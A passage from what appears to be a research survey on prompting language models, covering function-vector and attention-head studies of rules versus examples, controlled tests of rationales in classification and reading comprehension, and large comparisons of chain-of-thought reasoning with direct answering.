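Different processes inside a model can produce the same score, so researchers have also studied how models get from the prompt to the answer. At every token, each layer of a model updates a list of numbers called activations. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens and add it to the current token's activations. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. If a stated rule and a set of examples worked through the same heads, that might explain why their effects often overlap.

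### Extracting a function vector

A function vector is a list of numbers, taken from a few attention heads, that makes a model perform a task when added to the model's activations. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives the example of antonyms. A vector extracted from prompts like "hot: cold, fast: slow" leads a model to complete "good:" with "bad", even though the new prompt contains no examples.

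Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, used a method for this that Todd and colleagues introduced in 2024. They took ten-example prompts that the model answered correctly, recorded the output of every attention head at the last token before the answer, and averaged each head's output over 100 such prompts.

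Next, to find out which heads matter, they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is and the model usually fails. Then they replace one head's output with its average from the successful prompts. The head's score is how much this raises the probability of the right answer. They select the 20 heads with the highest scores across tasks, and the function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

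Davidson and colleagues extended the method to rules, using prompts with a short rule, such as "Create an opposing term", followed by a question. Shuffling doesn't make a rule uninformative, so they replaced the rule with random tokens, a snippet of Wikipedia text ("The adult cattle egret") or a rule for another task.

They applied both versions to 50 datasets of simple tasks, such as translating a word or naming a capital, using Llama and OLMo models of up to 8 billion parameters. In the best models, adding the rule vector to a bare prompt raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50%. In the four Llama models they studied most closely, the written rules gave 71 to 85% accuracy, so the vector reproduces much, but not all, of a rule's effect.

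### Mostly different heads

The 20 heads for rules and the 20 for examples were mostly different. The two sets shared seven heads in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and four in the 8-billion-parameter one, with the same counts before and after instruction tuning. This is still far more overlap than expected by chance, which would be about 0.6 heads in the smaller model and 0.4 in the larger for two random sets of 20.

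The count may also understate how many heads examples and rules share. The top 20 heads for examples had average scores 2 to 5 times as high as the top 20 for rules, and the gap narrowed when the researchers included 100 heads. The effect of a rule therefore seems to be spread over more heads, so a cutoff at 20 leaves more of it out.

Adding both vectors to a bare or shuffled prompt usually gave higher accuracy than adding either one alone. The exception was the untuned 8B model, for which the researchers seem to have picked a poor layer. They think the result suggests that the two vectors carry different information and supports putting both rules and examples in prompts.

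A control experiment weakens that reading. Adding two vectors changes the activations more than adding one, so Davidson and colleagues also added the same vector twice. For some models and tests, this worked about as well as adding both vectors. They accept that part of the benefit comes from a stronger push in the same direction, but leave open how much. Doubling one vector was less effective at the best choice of layer and when they tested vectors on the other kind of prompt, so the stronger push probably doesn't explain the whole benefit.

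### An asymmetry that depends on the scale

Davidson and colleagues also scored each set of heads on the other kind of prompt. The table shows how much a head raised the probability of the right answer, in percentage points, averaged over the set:

| Model | Example heads, example prompts | Rule heads, example prompts | Example heads, rule prompts | Rule heads, rule prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
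| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.39 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, tuned | 2.56 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.67 |

The rule heads helped more on example prompts than the example heads did on rule prompts (0.37 points versus 0.19 in the last row). The researchers conclude that working out a task from a rule uses heads that play a minor role in learning from examples, and that the main example heads are less useful for rules. They consider learning from examples the more basic ability.

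The ranking reverses when the scores are compared as ratios. On example prompts, the rule heads achieved 16 to 25% of what the example heads did. On rule prompts, the example heads achieved 28 to 50% of what the rule heads did. The leading heads score higher on example prompts, which could produce the asymmetry in points.

The researchers also built mixed vectors, taking the heads from one kind of prompt and the activations from the other. Combining heads from rule prompts with activations from example prompts mostly worked better than the reverse. But this comparison changes the heads and the activations at once, so the example activations may just carry a stronger signal. I would not conclude much from the asymmetry.

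### What training adds

Tuning made rule vectors much more effective, but it seems not to have changed the example heads. The number of shared heads stayed the same, and so did the similarity of their activations under rules and examples. The heads found only with rules were, on average, several layers deeper than the example heads in untuned models, but at almost the same depth in tuned models.

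OLMo 2 comes in four versions, one for each stage of its training, so Davidson and colleagues could see when the change happened. Rule vectors improved after supervised training on instructions and again after training on preferences between answers. The final stage, reinforcement learning, had little effect. Camassa and Shiller's behavioural results on a later OLMo model fit this pattern.

A rule vector from a tuned model can also work in its untuned counterpart. In three untuned models, the vector brought accuracy close to what it achieved in the tuned version, but in the Llama 3.2 models it had no effect or slightly reduced accuracy. So at least some untuned models can already do the task when the vector supplies the signal, and tuning mainly improves how they get that signal from a written rule.

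### Heads that produce words for the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for what the two kinds of prompt have in common. They translated each head's output into the words it most strongly promotes. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, one head in layer 16 promotes "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", although the second prompt contains no word meaning "city".

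The researchers call such components lexical task heads. A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts of one kind, at least one of its ten top words is on a list of words for the task. Across 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of a task's heads were the same for rules and examples, counting only prompts the model answered correctly.

Heads that overlap in location may still do different jobs, so Yang and colleagues tested what they do. They took the heads' average activations from rule prompts or from example prompts, scaled them up, and inserted them into a prompt that contained only "Japan:". Activations from either source had similar effects, recovering between 10% and 90% of the model's performance depending on the task. Activations from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have this effect, so the heads probably carry more than a general topic.

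What the researchers call retrieval heads favour the answer itself ("Tokyo"), which the lexical heads don't supply. More retrieval heads did so when the lexical heads were more active. Lexical heads were also more active in prompts that succeeded than in those that failed, and amplifying them corrected some of the failures. In 14 of the 17 tasks, the number or strength of lexical heads rose with accuracy as the prompt gained examples.

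Ambiguous examples strengthened the attention heads for the wrong task. One prompt paired Siri with Apple and Hwasong-6, a missile, with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a film car. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge", since North Korea could be either the missile's maker or its country. In another test, the model had to pick the even number from each pair. It scored 94% when the examples identified that rule and 0% when they also fitted "pick the first number". The evidence theory predicts such errors when examples are ambiguous.

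The method relies on subjective word lists, although lists written by three newer models led to similar heads. It misses any head whose output doesn't correspond to words. It also suits tasks that a word or two can describe, so a rule such as "Complaint if something went wrong, even if the message also asks for something" would be harder to find this way.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Davidson and colleagues report mostly separate heads and Yang and colleagues report mostly shared ones, but they studied different kinds of heads. When Yang and colleagues extracted function vectors from the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the top 20 function-vector heads barely overlapped with the lexical heads. Function-vector heads are selected by their effect on the answer and lexical heads by the words they promote, and a model can contain both kinds.

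Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a similar split without using any rules. They presented seven relations, such as antonyms, through examples in English, in another language, and as multiple choice. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly perpendicular to those from multiple-choice prompts. One antonym vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly made the model produce an opening bracket. A different set of heads represented the relation consistently across formats, and in four models it shared at most 4 of its top 20 heads with the function-vector set.

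A function vector therefore encodes both the task and the layout of the prompt, so some of the difference between rule vectors and example vectors may come from layout. Layout is less likely to explain the separate heads, because the same function-vector heads still ranked highest when Opiełka and colleagues moved activations from one format to another.

The findings could also describe different stages of processing. Yang and colleagues suggest that models detect the task in different ways, because a rule states it and examples only imply it, but then form a common representation of it. Davidson and colleagues' data partly fit this, as the heads that rules and examples shared tended to be in later layers, where the activations from the two were also more alike. But none of these studies traced a signal from the function-vector heads to the lexical ones, so the two may just as well work in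 parallel.

### When one part of a prompt changes another

Examples on their own combine almost additively inside a model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, extracted a vector for each example by blocking the model's final token from attending to the other examples. A weighted sum of these vectors closely matched the function vector of the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction). Adding this sum to a bare prompt also recovered most of the original function vector's effect.

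The weight on each example depended on the other examples in the prompt. When a prompt mixed ambiguous examples with identifying ones, the heads attended more to the identifying ones, and this effect was stronger when the examples could exchange information. This is consistent with the evidence theory but doesn't confirm that log-odds add, because later layers still have to turn the summed vector into an answer, and the experiment included no rules.

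Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) found in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* that examples can change how a model represents the instruction. In their puzzle, each fruit has a place on a hidden grid. The prompt lists the fruits along a random walk, then a few pairs such as "lime" and "cucumber" show the required move, two steps to the right. The model must make the same move from a new fruit. The researchers call these pairs the instruction, since "right" has no fixed meaning on a grid that could be rotated. But they are still input–output pairs, so a written rule might behave differently.

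Putting solved puzzles before the new one, with the fruits in different positions, raised accuracy. GPT-6.1 Terra passed 80% with 32 solved puzzles. Part of the gain came from elimination, because on the 4×4 grid the pairs and the question rule out all but three of the 16 fruits. But the models also picked the right fruit from those three more often than chance.

In three Qwen3 models, adding the solved puzzles moved the map of the grid to a different part of the activation space, and the representations of the fruits in the instruction lined up with it more closely. The map itself did not improve, since a simple classifier could tell which fruits were neighbours equally well with and without the puzzles. The examples changed how the model processed another part of the prompt, which is one way two parts can become complements.

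To test whether the models used the map, the researchers erased it from the activations and compared the damage with the effect of erasing random directions. Relative to this control, erasing the map did more harm with 16 solved puzzles than with none in all 15 comparisons, 12 of them statistically significant. But this difference came largely from a change in the control. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the 4×4 grid, erasing the map lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.117 without solved puzzles and 0.106 with them, while the damage from random erasure fell from 0.221 to 0.052. The conclusion therefore depends on random erasure being a fair measure of how fragile the model is in general.

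### From heads to scores

A rule and examples can rely on mostly separate heads and still substitute for each other in behaviour. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, only 4 of the 20 heads were shared. On Davidson and colleagues' tasks, this model scored 8% with a bare prompt, 85% with a rule and 85% with ten examples. Because either ingredient alone nearly solves the task, even a perfect score with both would give an interaction of −62 points, which is heavy substitution.

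Shared heads also don't show whether rules and examples are complements or substitutes. If both strengthen the same lexical heads, and the right answer appears once those heads are active enough, they could be either, depending on the model's starting point, as in the evidence theory. To find out which, researchers would need to record the heads under all four prompts of the two-by-two comparison, but both studies recorded them only under rules and examples separately. Their tasks also leave out much of what rules and examples supply in practice. Davidson and colleagues dropped six datasets, including ones on sentiment and news topics, because the rules often did not specify the form of the answer.

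Inserting activations can show that they cause a behaviour, which a correlation cannot, but it does not show how much the model normally relies on them. Yang and colleagues amplified the attention heads for "Python" while a model was completing JavaScript code. With a moderate boost, the model switched to Python 90% of the time. In their printed example, the model continued in JavaScript at the heads' normal strength, switched to Python at six times that strength, and repeated the word "Python" at ten times.

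## Controlled tests of rationales in classification and reading comprehension

By 2022, adding rationales to the examples in a prompt had brought large gains on arithmetic. Ye and Durrett tested whether they also help when a model has to read a short text and make a judgment about it. They kept the examples the same and changed only whether each had a rationale and whether it came before or after the answer. Accuracy rose by as much as 15 points in one case and fell by as much in another.

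The experiment tested Meta's OPT and three OpenAI models: GPT-3, InstructGPT and the newer text-davinci-002. Each model answered 250 test questions for each of three tasks.

The first task used synthetic passages of eight short sentences, such as "Mary hangs out with Danielle" and "Danielle is a student". To answer "Who hangs out with a student?", a model has to combine those two sentences. The other six are decoys, in which someone else hangs out with a plumber and someone else agrees with a student. A model that matched only "hangs out with" and ignored the occupation would be right half the time.

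Another task used a version of HotpotQA with misleading paragraphs added. InstructGPT had answered half of the questions correctly in a trial run and missed the other half, so a score near 50% is unsurprising. The last task was natural language inference on e-SNLI, a dataset with human-written rationales.

### One item in two orders

In one e-SNLI item, someone dressed in black is bowling at the last pin, and the model has to say whether it follows that the person is a girl. The text doesn't settle this, so the right label is "Neither". As an example in a prompt, the item can have three endings:

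| Prompt | How the example ends |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | Neither |
| Explain-then-predict | Because not every person is a girl, this answer is Neither. |
| Predict-then-explain | Neither, because not every person is a girl. |

These are the accuracies, averaged over three to five random sets of examples:

| Task | Model | Direct | Predict-then-explain | Explain-then-predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
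| Synthetic | OPT | 40.5 | 40.2 | 29.6 |
| Synthetic | GPT-3 | 49.5 | 51.3 | 47.1 |
| Synthetic | InstructGPT | 54.8 | 53.6 | 58.5 |
| Synthetic | text-davinci-002 | 72.0 | 81.1 | 86.9 |
| HotpotQA | OPT | 49.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3 | 49.1 | 48.7 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | InstructGPT | 53.2 | 51.5 | 58.2 |
| HotpotQA | text-davinci-002 | 77.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| e-SNLI | OPT | 44.0 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
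| e-SNLI | GPT-3 | 43.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| e-SNLI | InstructGPT | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| e-SNLI | text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

In predict-then-explain, the model reads rationales in the prompt but writes its own only after answering, too late to affect the answer. This format changed accuracy by less than 3 points relative to direct answering in nine of the 12 rows. Switching from it to explain-then-predict changed accuracy by at least 4 points in every row, raising it in seven and lowering it in five. So most of the benefit and most of the harm seem to come from the rationale the model writes before it answers. The most extreme case is InstructGPT on e-SNLI, where predict-then-explain raised accuracy by 2.6 points over direct answering and switching to explain-then-predict then lowered it by 17.6.

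The main exception is text-davinci-002 on the synthetic task, where rationales in the examples accounted for 9 of the 15 points gained. This model improved on all three tasks with explain-then-predict. Ye and Durrett could not explain why it differed from InstructGPT, because OpenAI had not described how it built the model.

InstructGPT's 15-point loss on e-SNLI is clearer than text-davinci-002's 6.5-point gain on the same task. Judging by the variation between sets of examples, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the loss and about 4.5 for the gain, so the gain could be chance. OPT and GPT-3 were also weak at e-SNLI to begin with, scoring 43 to 44% on a task with three labels.

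### What a false rationale reveals

Ye and Durrett checked the models' rationales for two faults. A rationale is nonfactual if it contradicts the text, and inconsistent if it doesn't support the model's answer. In one synthetic passage, James punches Jonathan, who is a tailor. GPT-3 wrote that Jonathan was a typist and concluded that James punches a typist, so its rationale was consistent but nonfactual. When asked which of two men was older, InstructGPT wrote a rationale that was factual but inconsistent. It correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, but then named the man born in 1835.

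On the synthetic task a program could check both properties. These results come from a single set of examples, and the last column counts right answers with factual rationales plus wrong answers with nonfactual ones:

| Model and order | Right answer | Factual | Consistent | Answer and facts agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, explain-then-predict | 30.0% | 77.2% | 47.2% | 45.6% |
| InstructGPT, explain-then-predict | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% | 66.5% |
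| InstructGPT, predict-then-explain | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% | 89.6% |
| text-davinci-002, explain-then-predict | 86.0% | 91.6% | 85.2% | 91.2% |

OPT's rationales were mostly true, but fewer than half both fitted the question and led to the answer. OPT apparently copied sentences from the passage without picking the relevant ones. It scored 30%, not far above the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four people who do something to someone else.

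When InstructGPT gave its answer before its rationale, the rationale nearly always supported the answer, but almost half of the rationales were false. The model would output a name, then a made-up fact to justify it. These false rationales could not have caused the errors, since they came after the answers, but they were a good sign that an answer was wrong.

To correct InstructGPT's answers, Ye and Durrett went through its five most probable answers in order and took the first whose rationale matched the passage. Accuracy on the synthetic task rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

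On real text there is no exact match to look for, so they measured how many of the rationale's words also appear in the source. They then trained a small statistical model to adjust the label probabilities using this measure. With 128 labeled items, accuracy on e-SNLI rose from 59.4% to 68.5%. Most of that gain did not come from the rationales, since adjusting the probabilities without the word overlap already gave 65.4%.

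The link between bad rationales and wrong answers also appears in newer models, though not in every case. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Elbakian and Carton (2025) had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro quote evidence from a document before labeling it, then compared the quotations with the evidence people had marked. On scientific claims, GPT-4's quotations scored 0.76 out of 1 for agreement when its label was right and 0.11 when it was wrong. On a reading comprehension set, the scores were closer, at 0.71 and 0.59, and Gemini had no gap.

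The large gap is partly due to how the task is designed. If an abstract contains no evidence about a claim, there is nothing correct to quote, so a model that wrongly finds support in it gets both the label and the quotation wrong.

A rationale can also be true and consistent but leave out what decided the answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* by inserting a word into the input and, when the answer changed, checking whether the rationale mentioned that word. In one case, describing a building as "greyish" switched Qwen2.5-72B's label from "neutral" to "entailment", but the rationale did not mention the color. Across 75 models, the larger and more capable ones were better at mentioning the words that affected their answers.

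### The same examples with different rationales

Whether a rationale helps can depend on the order of its sentences. For the synthetic task, Ye and Durrett also reversed the two sentences in each rationale, changing "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle" to "Mary hangs out with Danielle and Danielle is a student". With explain-then-predict, InstructGPT fell from 58.5% to 50.6%, below its score for direct answering, and text-davinci-002 fell from 86.9% to 75.3%. This is probably because the reversed rationale begins with the answer, so the model has to choose a name before generating any reasoning.

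Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of a rationale's wording more systematically in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, using Google's PaLM-540B. They started with prompts of four to six examples, each with a human-written rationale. Then they removed one example from the prompt, had the model generate up to 1,024 rationales for it, and kept those that ended in the right answer. They put the example back with one of these rationales in place of the human one and measured accuracy again.

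With the same examples, accuracy varied substantially depending on the rationales used. The model's own rationales often led to higher accuracy than human-written ones. On e-SNLI, SST-2 (the sentiment of a sentence) and WiC (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences), human-written rationales led to lower accuracy than no rationales.

Wang and colleagues also compared direct answering with human-written rationales on a wider range of tasks. The last column of the table gives the results of a vote over 40 sampled rationales:

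| Task | Direct | Human-written rationales | Vote over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI round 1 (adversarial inference) | 69.1 | 68.8 | 78.5 |
| ANLI round 2 | 55.8 | 58.9 | 64.5 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 85.8 | 81.0 | 88.4 |
| RTE (inference) | 84.8 | 79.1 | 86.3 |
| MNLI (inference) | 82.7 | 72.0 | 79.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), no passage | 71.3 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| BoolQ, with passage | 89.7 | 85.4 | 90.6 |
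| HotpotQA, no documents | 27.1 | 28.9 | 33.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 84.4 | 86.4 | 90.0 |
| WiC (word meaning) | 67.6 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 94.6 | 87.8 | 91.1 |
| QQP (whether two questions are the same) | 84.1 | 75.6 | 78.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 17.9 | 56.5 | 74.4 |

The same kind of rationale that tripled the score on mathematics lowered scores by 5 to 11 points on the three ordinary inference sets and by 7 to 9 points on sentiment and question matching.

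BoolQ is the most informative comparison because it asks the same kind of question under two conditions. Rationales raised the score by 2.9 points when the model had to answer from memory, but lowered it by 4.3 when the model had a passage containing the answer. Scores also rose on the two other question sets without a passage. Writing out a rationale may help a model recall facts, which it doesn't need to do when a passage supplies them. But this can't fully explain the results, since ANLI also supplies the text and scores on round 2 rose by 3 points.

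Results from a single prompt can also be misleading. The 0.3-point loss on ANLI round 1 came from a prompt with six examples. Rationales raised accuracy by 3.7 points with three examples, by 2.9 points with nine, and by about 2 points with two other wordings of the question.

### A vote over 40 rationales

Normally a model writes one rationale, choosing the most probable word at each step, and its answer depends on that rationale. Wang and colleagues instead used a method called self-consistency. They sampled 40 rationales for each question, with some randomness in the choice of words, and took the most common answer.

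Suppose a question has two possible labels and 60% of the rationales the model might write lead to the right one. A majority vote over 40 random rationales is then right about 90% of the time, compared with 60% for a single rationale. But if only 40% of the rationales lead to the right label, the vote is right about 10% of the time. Voting makes it less likely that one bad rationale decides the answer, but it lowers accuracy when the model's reasoning tends toward the wrong label.

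A single rationale had lowered accuracy on eight of the 13 tasks. The vote raised accuracy above direct answering on four of those and recovered most of the loss on a fifth, WiC. On e-SNLI, for example, accuracy was 85.8% with direct answering, 81.0% with one rationale and 88.4% with the vote. The comparison was uneven, though, because direct answering got only one attempt. Voting over direct answers from several prompts might have raised its accuracy too.

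Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of varying the rationales, shuffling the examples and swapping in the model's own rationales, but the best vote of any kind still scored below direct answering, by 2.4 points on MNLI, 3.4 on SST-2 and 2.9 on QQP. On a second MNLI test set, it came within 0.3 points. They suggest that questions and answers like these are so common in the training text that the model does well from memory, and that writing out a rationale interferes.

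Wang and colleagues conclude that sampling the model's output contributes more to the method's success than any change to the prompt. WiC is an exception. With OpenAI's code-davinci-002, human-written rationales lowered accuracy from 65.5% to 55.5%, and a vote over 40 sampled rationales left it at 55.6%. When they replaced every rationale in the examples with one the model had generated, and took a vote over many such prompts, accuracy rose to 68.0%. The human-written rationales evidently caused errors that more sampling couldn't correct.

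### Ordinary and adversarial tests on newer models

The pattern from 2022 holds more weakly for models from 2024. Rationales usually make little difference or lower scores by a few points on ordinary inference and paraphrase tests, but they help more often on tests designed to make models fail.

In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) used eight examples, with or without rationales written by GPT-4o. They also tried a version in which each example has a rationale for every possible label, right or wrong, before the correct label. The model then does the same for the new item and chooses among its own arguments. These are GPT-4o's accuracies:

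| Test set | No rationales | For the right label | For every label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ordinary inference) | 90.95 | 90.00 | 90.25 |
| QQP (ordinary paraphrase) | 83.65 | 82.75 | 78.85 |
| ANLI round 1 (adversarial inference) | 70.67 | 75.58 | 77.40 |
| ANLI round 2 | 61.05 | 63.87 | 67.61 |
| ANLI round 3 | 61.58 | 65.07 | 67.70 |
| HANS (adversarial inference) | 88.05 | 86.35 | 88.85 |
| PAWS (adversarial paraphrase) | 65.15 | 63.80 | 70.85 |

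The losses of about 1 point on SNLI and QQP are no larger than the variation between random draws of examples and questions. On e-SNLI, whose items come from SNLI, rationales had lowered PaLM's score by nearly 5 points and InstructGPT's by 15. Gemini 1.5 Pro still lost 4.1 points on SNLI, from 89.8% to 85.7%, which is much more than random variation would explain.

The gains on ANLI were 3 to 5 points, and GPT-4o also improved on three other adversarial inference sets. Arguing for every label did even better on all the adversarial sets, and across five models it beat both other methods on at least six of the eight sets. But it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by nearly 5 points on QQP, a set of ordinary questions.

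The effect of rationales also depends on model size, at least when the prompt has no examples. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) found that, on Chinese language tasks, reasoning before giving the label went from harmful to helpful as model size increased.

### The two orders on newer models

Elbakian and Carton repeated the comparison of the two orders, with four or six examples per prompt and 300 test items per task. Their rationales were quotations from the document instead of explanations. The tasks were reading comprehension (MultiRC), checking a claim against a scientific abstract (SciFact), spotting personal attacks, and two medical tasks with long documents. In the table, "after" means predict-then-explain and "before" means explain-then-predict:

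| Task | GPT-4, direct | After | Before | Gemini 1.5 Pro, direct | After | Before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 89.3 | 89.7 | 86.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 | 87.4 |
| SciFact | 84.3 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Personal attacks | 77.7 | 79.0 | 74.3 | 70.3 | 72.8 | 69.0 |
| Evidence Inference (medical) | 80.9 | 87.0 | 88.8 | 76.7 | 83.9 | 83.1 |
| HealthFC (medical) | 73.3 | 83.5 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.9 | 81.9 |

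GPT-4's results on the first three tasks resemble InstructGPT's on e-SNLI, but the effects are much smaller. Quoting after the label raised scores by 0.4 to 2.7 points, and quoting before it lowered them by 1.0 to 3.4. None of these differences is convincing on its own with 300 items, since each score has a standard error of about 2 points. Elbakian and Carton did find that GPT-4 scored significantly higher when it answered first than when it quoted first on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC. Gemini showed no significant difference on any task.

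The gains on the medical tasks are probably smaller than they look. On Evidence Inference, GPT-4 failed to produce any valid quotation for 40% of the articles when it had to quote first. The study's counts of right and wrong labels add up to only 179 of the 300 articles, so the score of 88.8% evidently leaves the failures out. If the omitted articles were harder, the score is too high. Gemini failed on only one HealthFC document, so its 3.2-point gain there doesn't have this problem, but the gain is small enough to be chance.

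In *FEANEL* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4o classified mistakes in school pupils' English essays better when it explained the mistake before naming its type, both without an example and with a detailed one. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) also considers the two orders separately and warns that, on the existing evidence, neither can be relied on to improve performance. Since the better order differs between tasks and models, a developer would have to test both.

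### Who writes the rationale

The closest recent test to the 2022 experiments also varied the source of the rationales. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used six examples with no rationales, human-written ones, ones by the tested model itself, or ones by GPT-4o mini or o3-mini. These are the accuracies on e-SNLI, averaged over five runs:

| Model | None | Human | Its own | GPT-4o mini | o3-mini |
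|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.3 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.5 | 80.7 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 43.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 67.8 | 63.9 | 74.2 | 67.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.9 | 60.9 | 59.1 | 53.5 | 47.2 |
| Average | 72.4 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 70.1 | 60.8 |

On average, human-written rationales made no difference, but that average hides a gain of 7 points for one model and a loss of 7 for another. The o3-mini rationales raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 3 points and lowered Llama 3.3 70B's by 30. Losses as large as InstructGPT's are therefore still possible, even in a 70-billion-parameter model. (There were only 168 items to draw on, so differences of a few points mean little.)

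For e-SNLI, Dhaini and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini and o3-mini for one sentence that connected the two statements without hinting at the label. This put the models' rationales at a disadvantage, because they had to leave out what a reader most needs, an explanation of why the connection amounts to entailment, contradiction or neither. The instructions for the other tasks had no such restriction, so the table is weak evidence that people write better inference rationales than models do.

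The models' own rationales had a different problem, a conflict between the prompt's rule and its examples. As printed, the rule puts the answer before a three-step explanation, but the examples put the explanation first. This may have contributed to the uneven results.

Results on the other tasks differed widely. Rationales written by GPT-4o mini or o3-mini raised average accuracy from 67% to at least 90% on true-or-false logic expressions, and from 59% to at least 80% on spotting the sarcastic sentence in a pair. The logic result is unsurprising because evaluating an expression is much like arithmetic.

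The sarcasm result is less expected, because PaLM 2's best examples for sarcasm gave the answer directly. The choice of examples may partly explain it. Dhaini and colleagues chose items that the model had got wrong without examples, and when these were shown with only their labels, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 65.2% to 60.9%. A rationale adds more when an example is puzzling without one. The source of the rationales also mattered, since the models' own rationales left the average sarcasm score at 56%.

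On ECQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, human-written rationales lowered average accuracy from 79.1% to 77.3%. Dhaini and colleagues then used another selection of examples to test whether it matters that each rationale belongs to its example. They gave each example a rationale written for a different one:

| Human-written rationales | e-SNLI | ECQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | 80.4 |
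| Matching | 76.2 | 77.4 |
| Swapped between examples | 65.6 | 77.6 |

The content of the rationales mattered on e-SNLI, where matching rationales raised scores by 2.5 points and mismatched ones lowered them by 8. On ECQA, the models did equally well with the right rationales and the wrong ones, and better with none.

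## Large comparisons of reasoning with direct answering

Each controlled test covered too few tasks to show which kinds of task gain from a chain of thought. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) investigated this by combining a survey of published results with their own experiments.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" reviews all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing, and analyzes the 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answering. Those papers contained 1,218 comparisons. On average, chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network, by 12.3 points on mathematics, and by 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

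Sprague and colleagues don't count that last 0.7 points as a success, because a chain of thought uses more computation than a single direct answer. Published results may also overstate the benefit of chain of thought, since researchers are more likely to report a method when it works.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" also reports its own experiments on 14 models and 20 datasets. Reasoning before answering improved scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but made little or no difference on everyday reasoning, language understanding and reading comprehension. Of 182 comparisons outside mathematics and symbolic tasks, 59 showed a statistically significant gain. The threshold was strict (p below 0.00027, to allow for the number of tests), so there may be small real gains among the other 123. Putting examples in the prompt had little effect on which tasks benefited.

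### Where the gains came from

Of the 59 significant gains, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro, which mix questions from many subjects. Sprague and colleagues split these questions by whether an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's response. Up to 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from questions where one appeared.

The average gain on a mixed test may therefore not match the gain on any of its parts. If a quarter of the questions, such as those in physics, gain 16 points and the rest, such as those in history, gain nothing, the whole test shows a gain of 4. A developer who relied on that average would expect too much improvement on history questions and too little on physics questions.

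Another experiment separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Suppose Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says that this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to solve 1.2 × n = 48, and carrying it out gives n = 40. The researchers had models write such plans as short programs. On most datasets, models that had a plan but answered at once got only part of the benefit. They did better when they worked through the plan step by step, and usually better still when ordinary software ran it. So chain of thought seems to help mainly by letting a model carry out steps and track the results, and judging whether a review is positive involves few such steps.

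Newer models mostly fit this account, with exceptions in both directions. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a larger gain from slow thinking on mathematics than on medical questions. But in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), reasoning helped models answer simple factual questions that need no calculation, apparently by helping them recall what they had learned. The gain was not clearly larger on complex questions than on simple ones. The recall explanation fits the earlier result on BoolQ, where rationales helped PaLM only when it had no passage to read.

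Some symbolic tasks do not benefit from reasoning. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests operations on individual characters, such as finding the longest string in a list. With one example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with its thinking mode off and 81.9% with it on. Thinking mode made no difference to Gemma4-31B's score.

### Seven strategies for classification

Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *TextReasoningBench*, concentrated on classification. They used five datasets: news topics (AG News), the kind of answer a question calls for (TREC), the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), irony in tweets (SemEval-2018) and sarcasm in tweets (iSarcasmEval). They compared direct answering with six ways of reasoning, all without examples in the main experiment:

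- Chain of thought adds "Let's think step by step".
- Self-consistency takes a vote over several chains of thought.
- Long chain of thought allows up to 2,048 tokens instead of 512.
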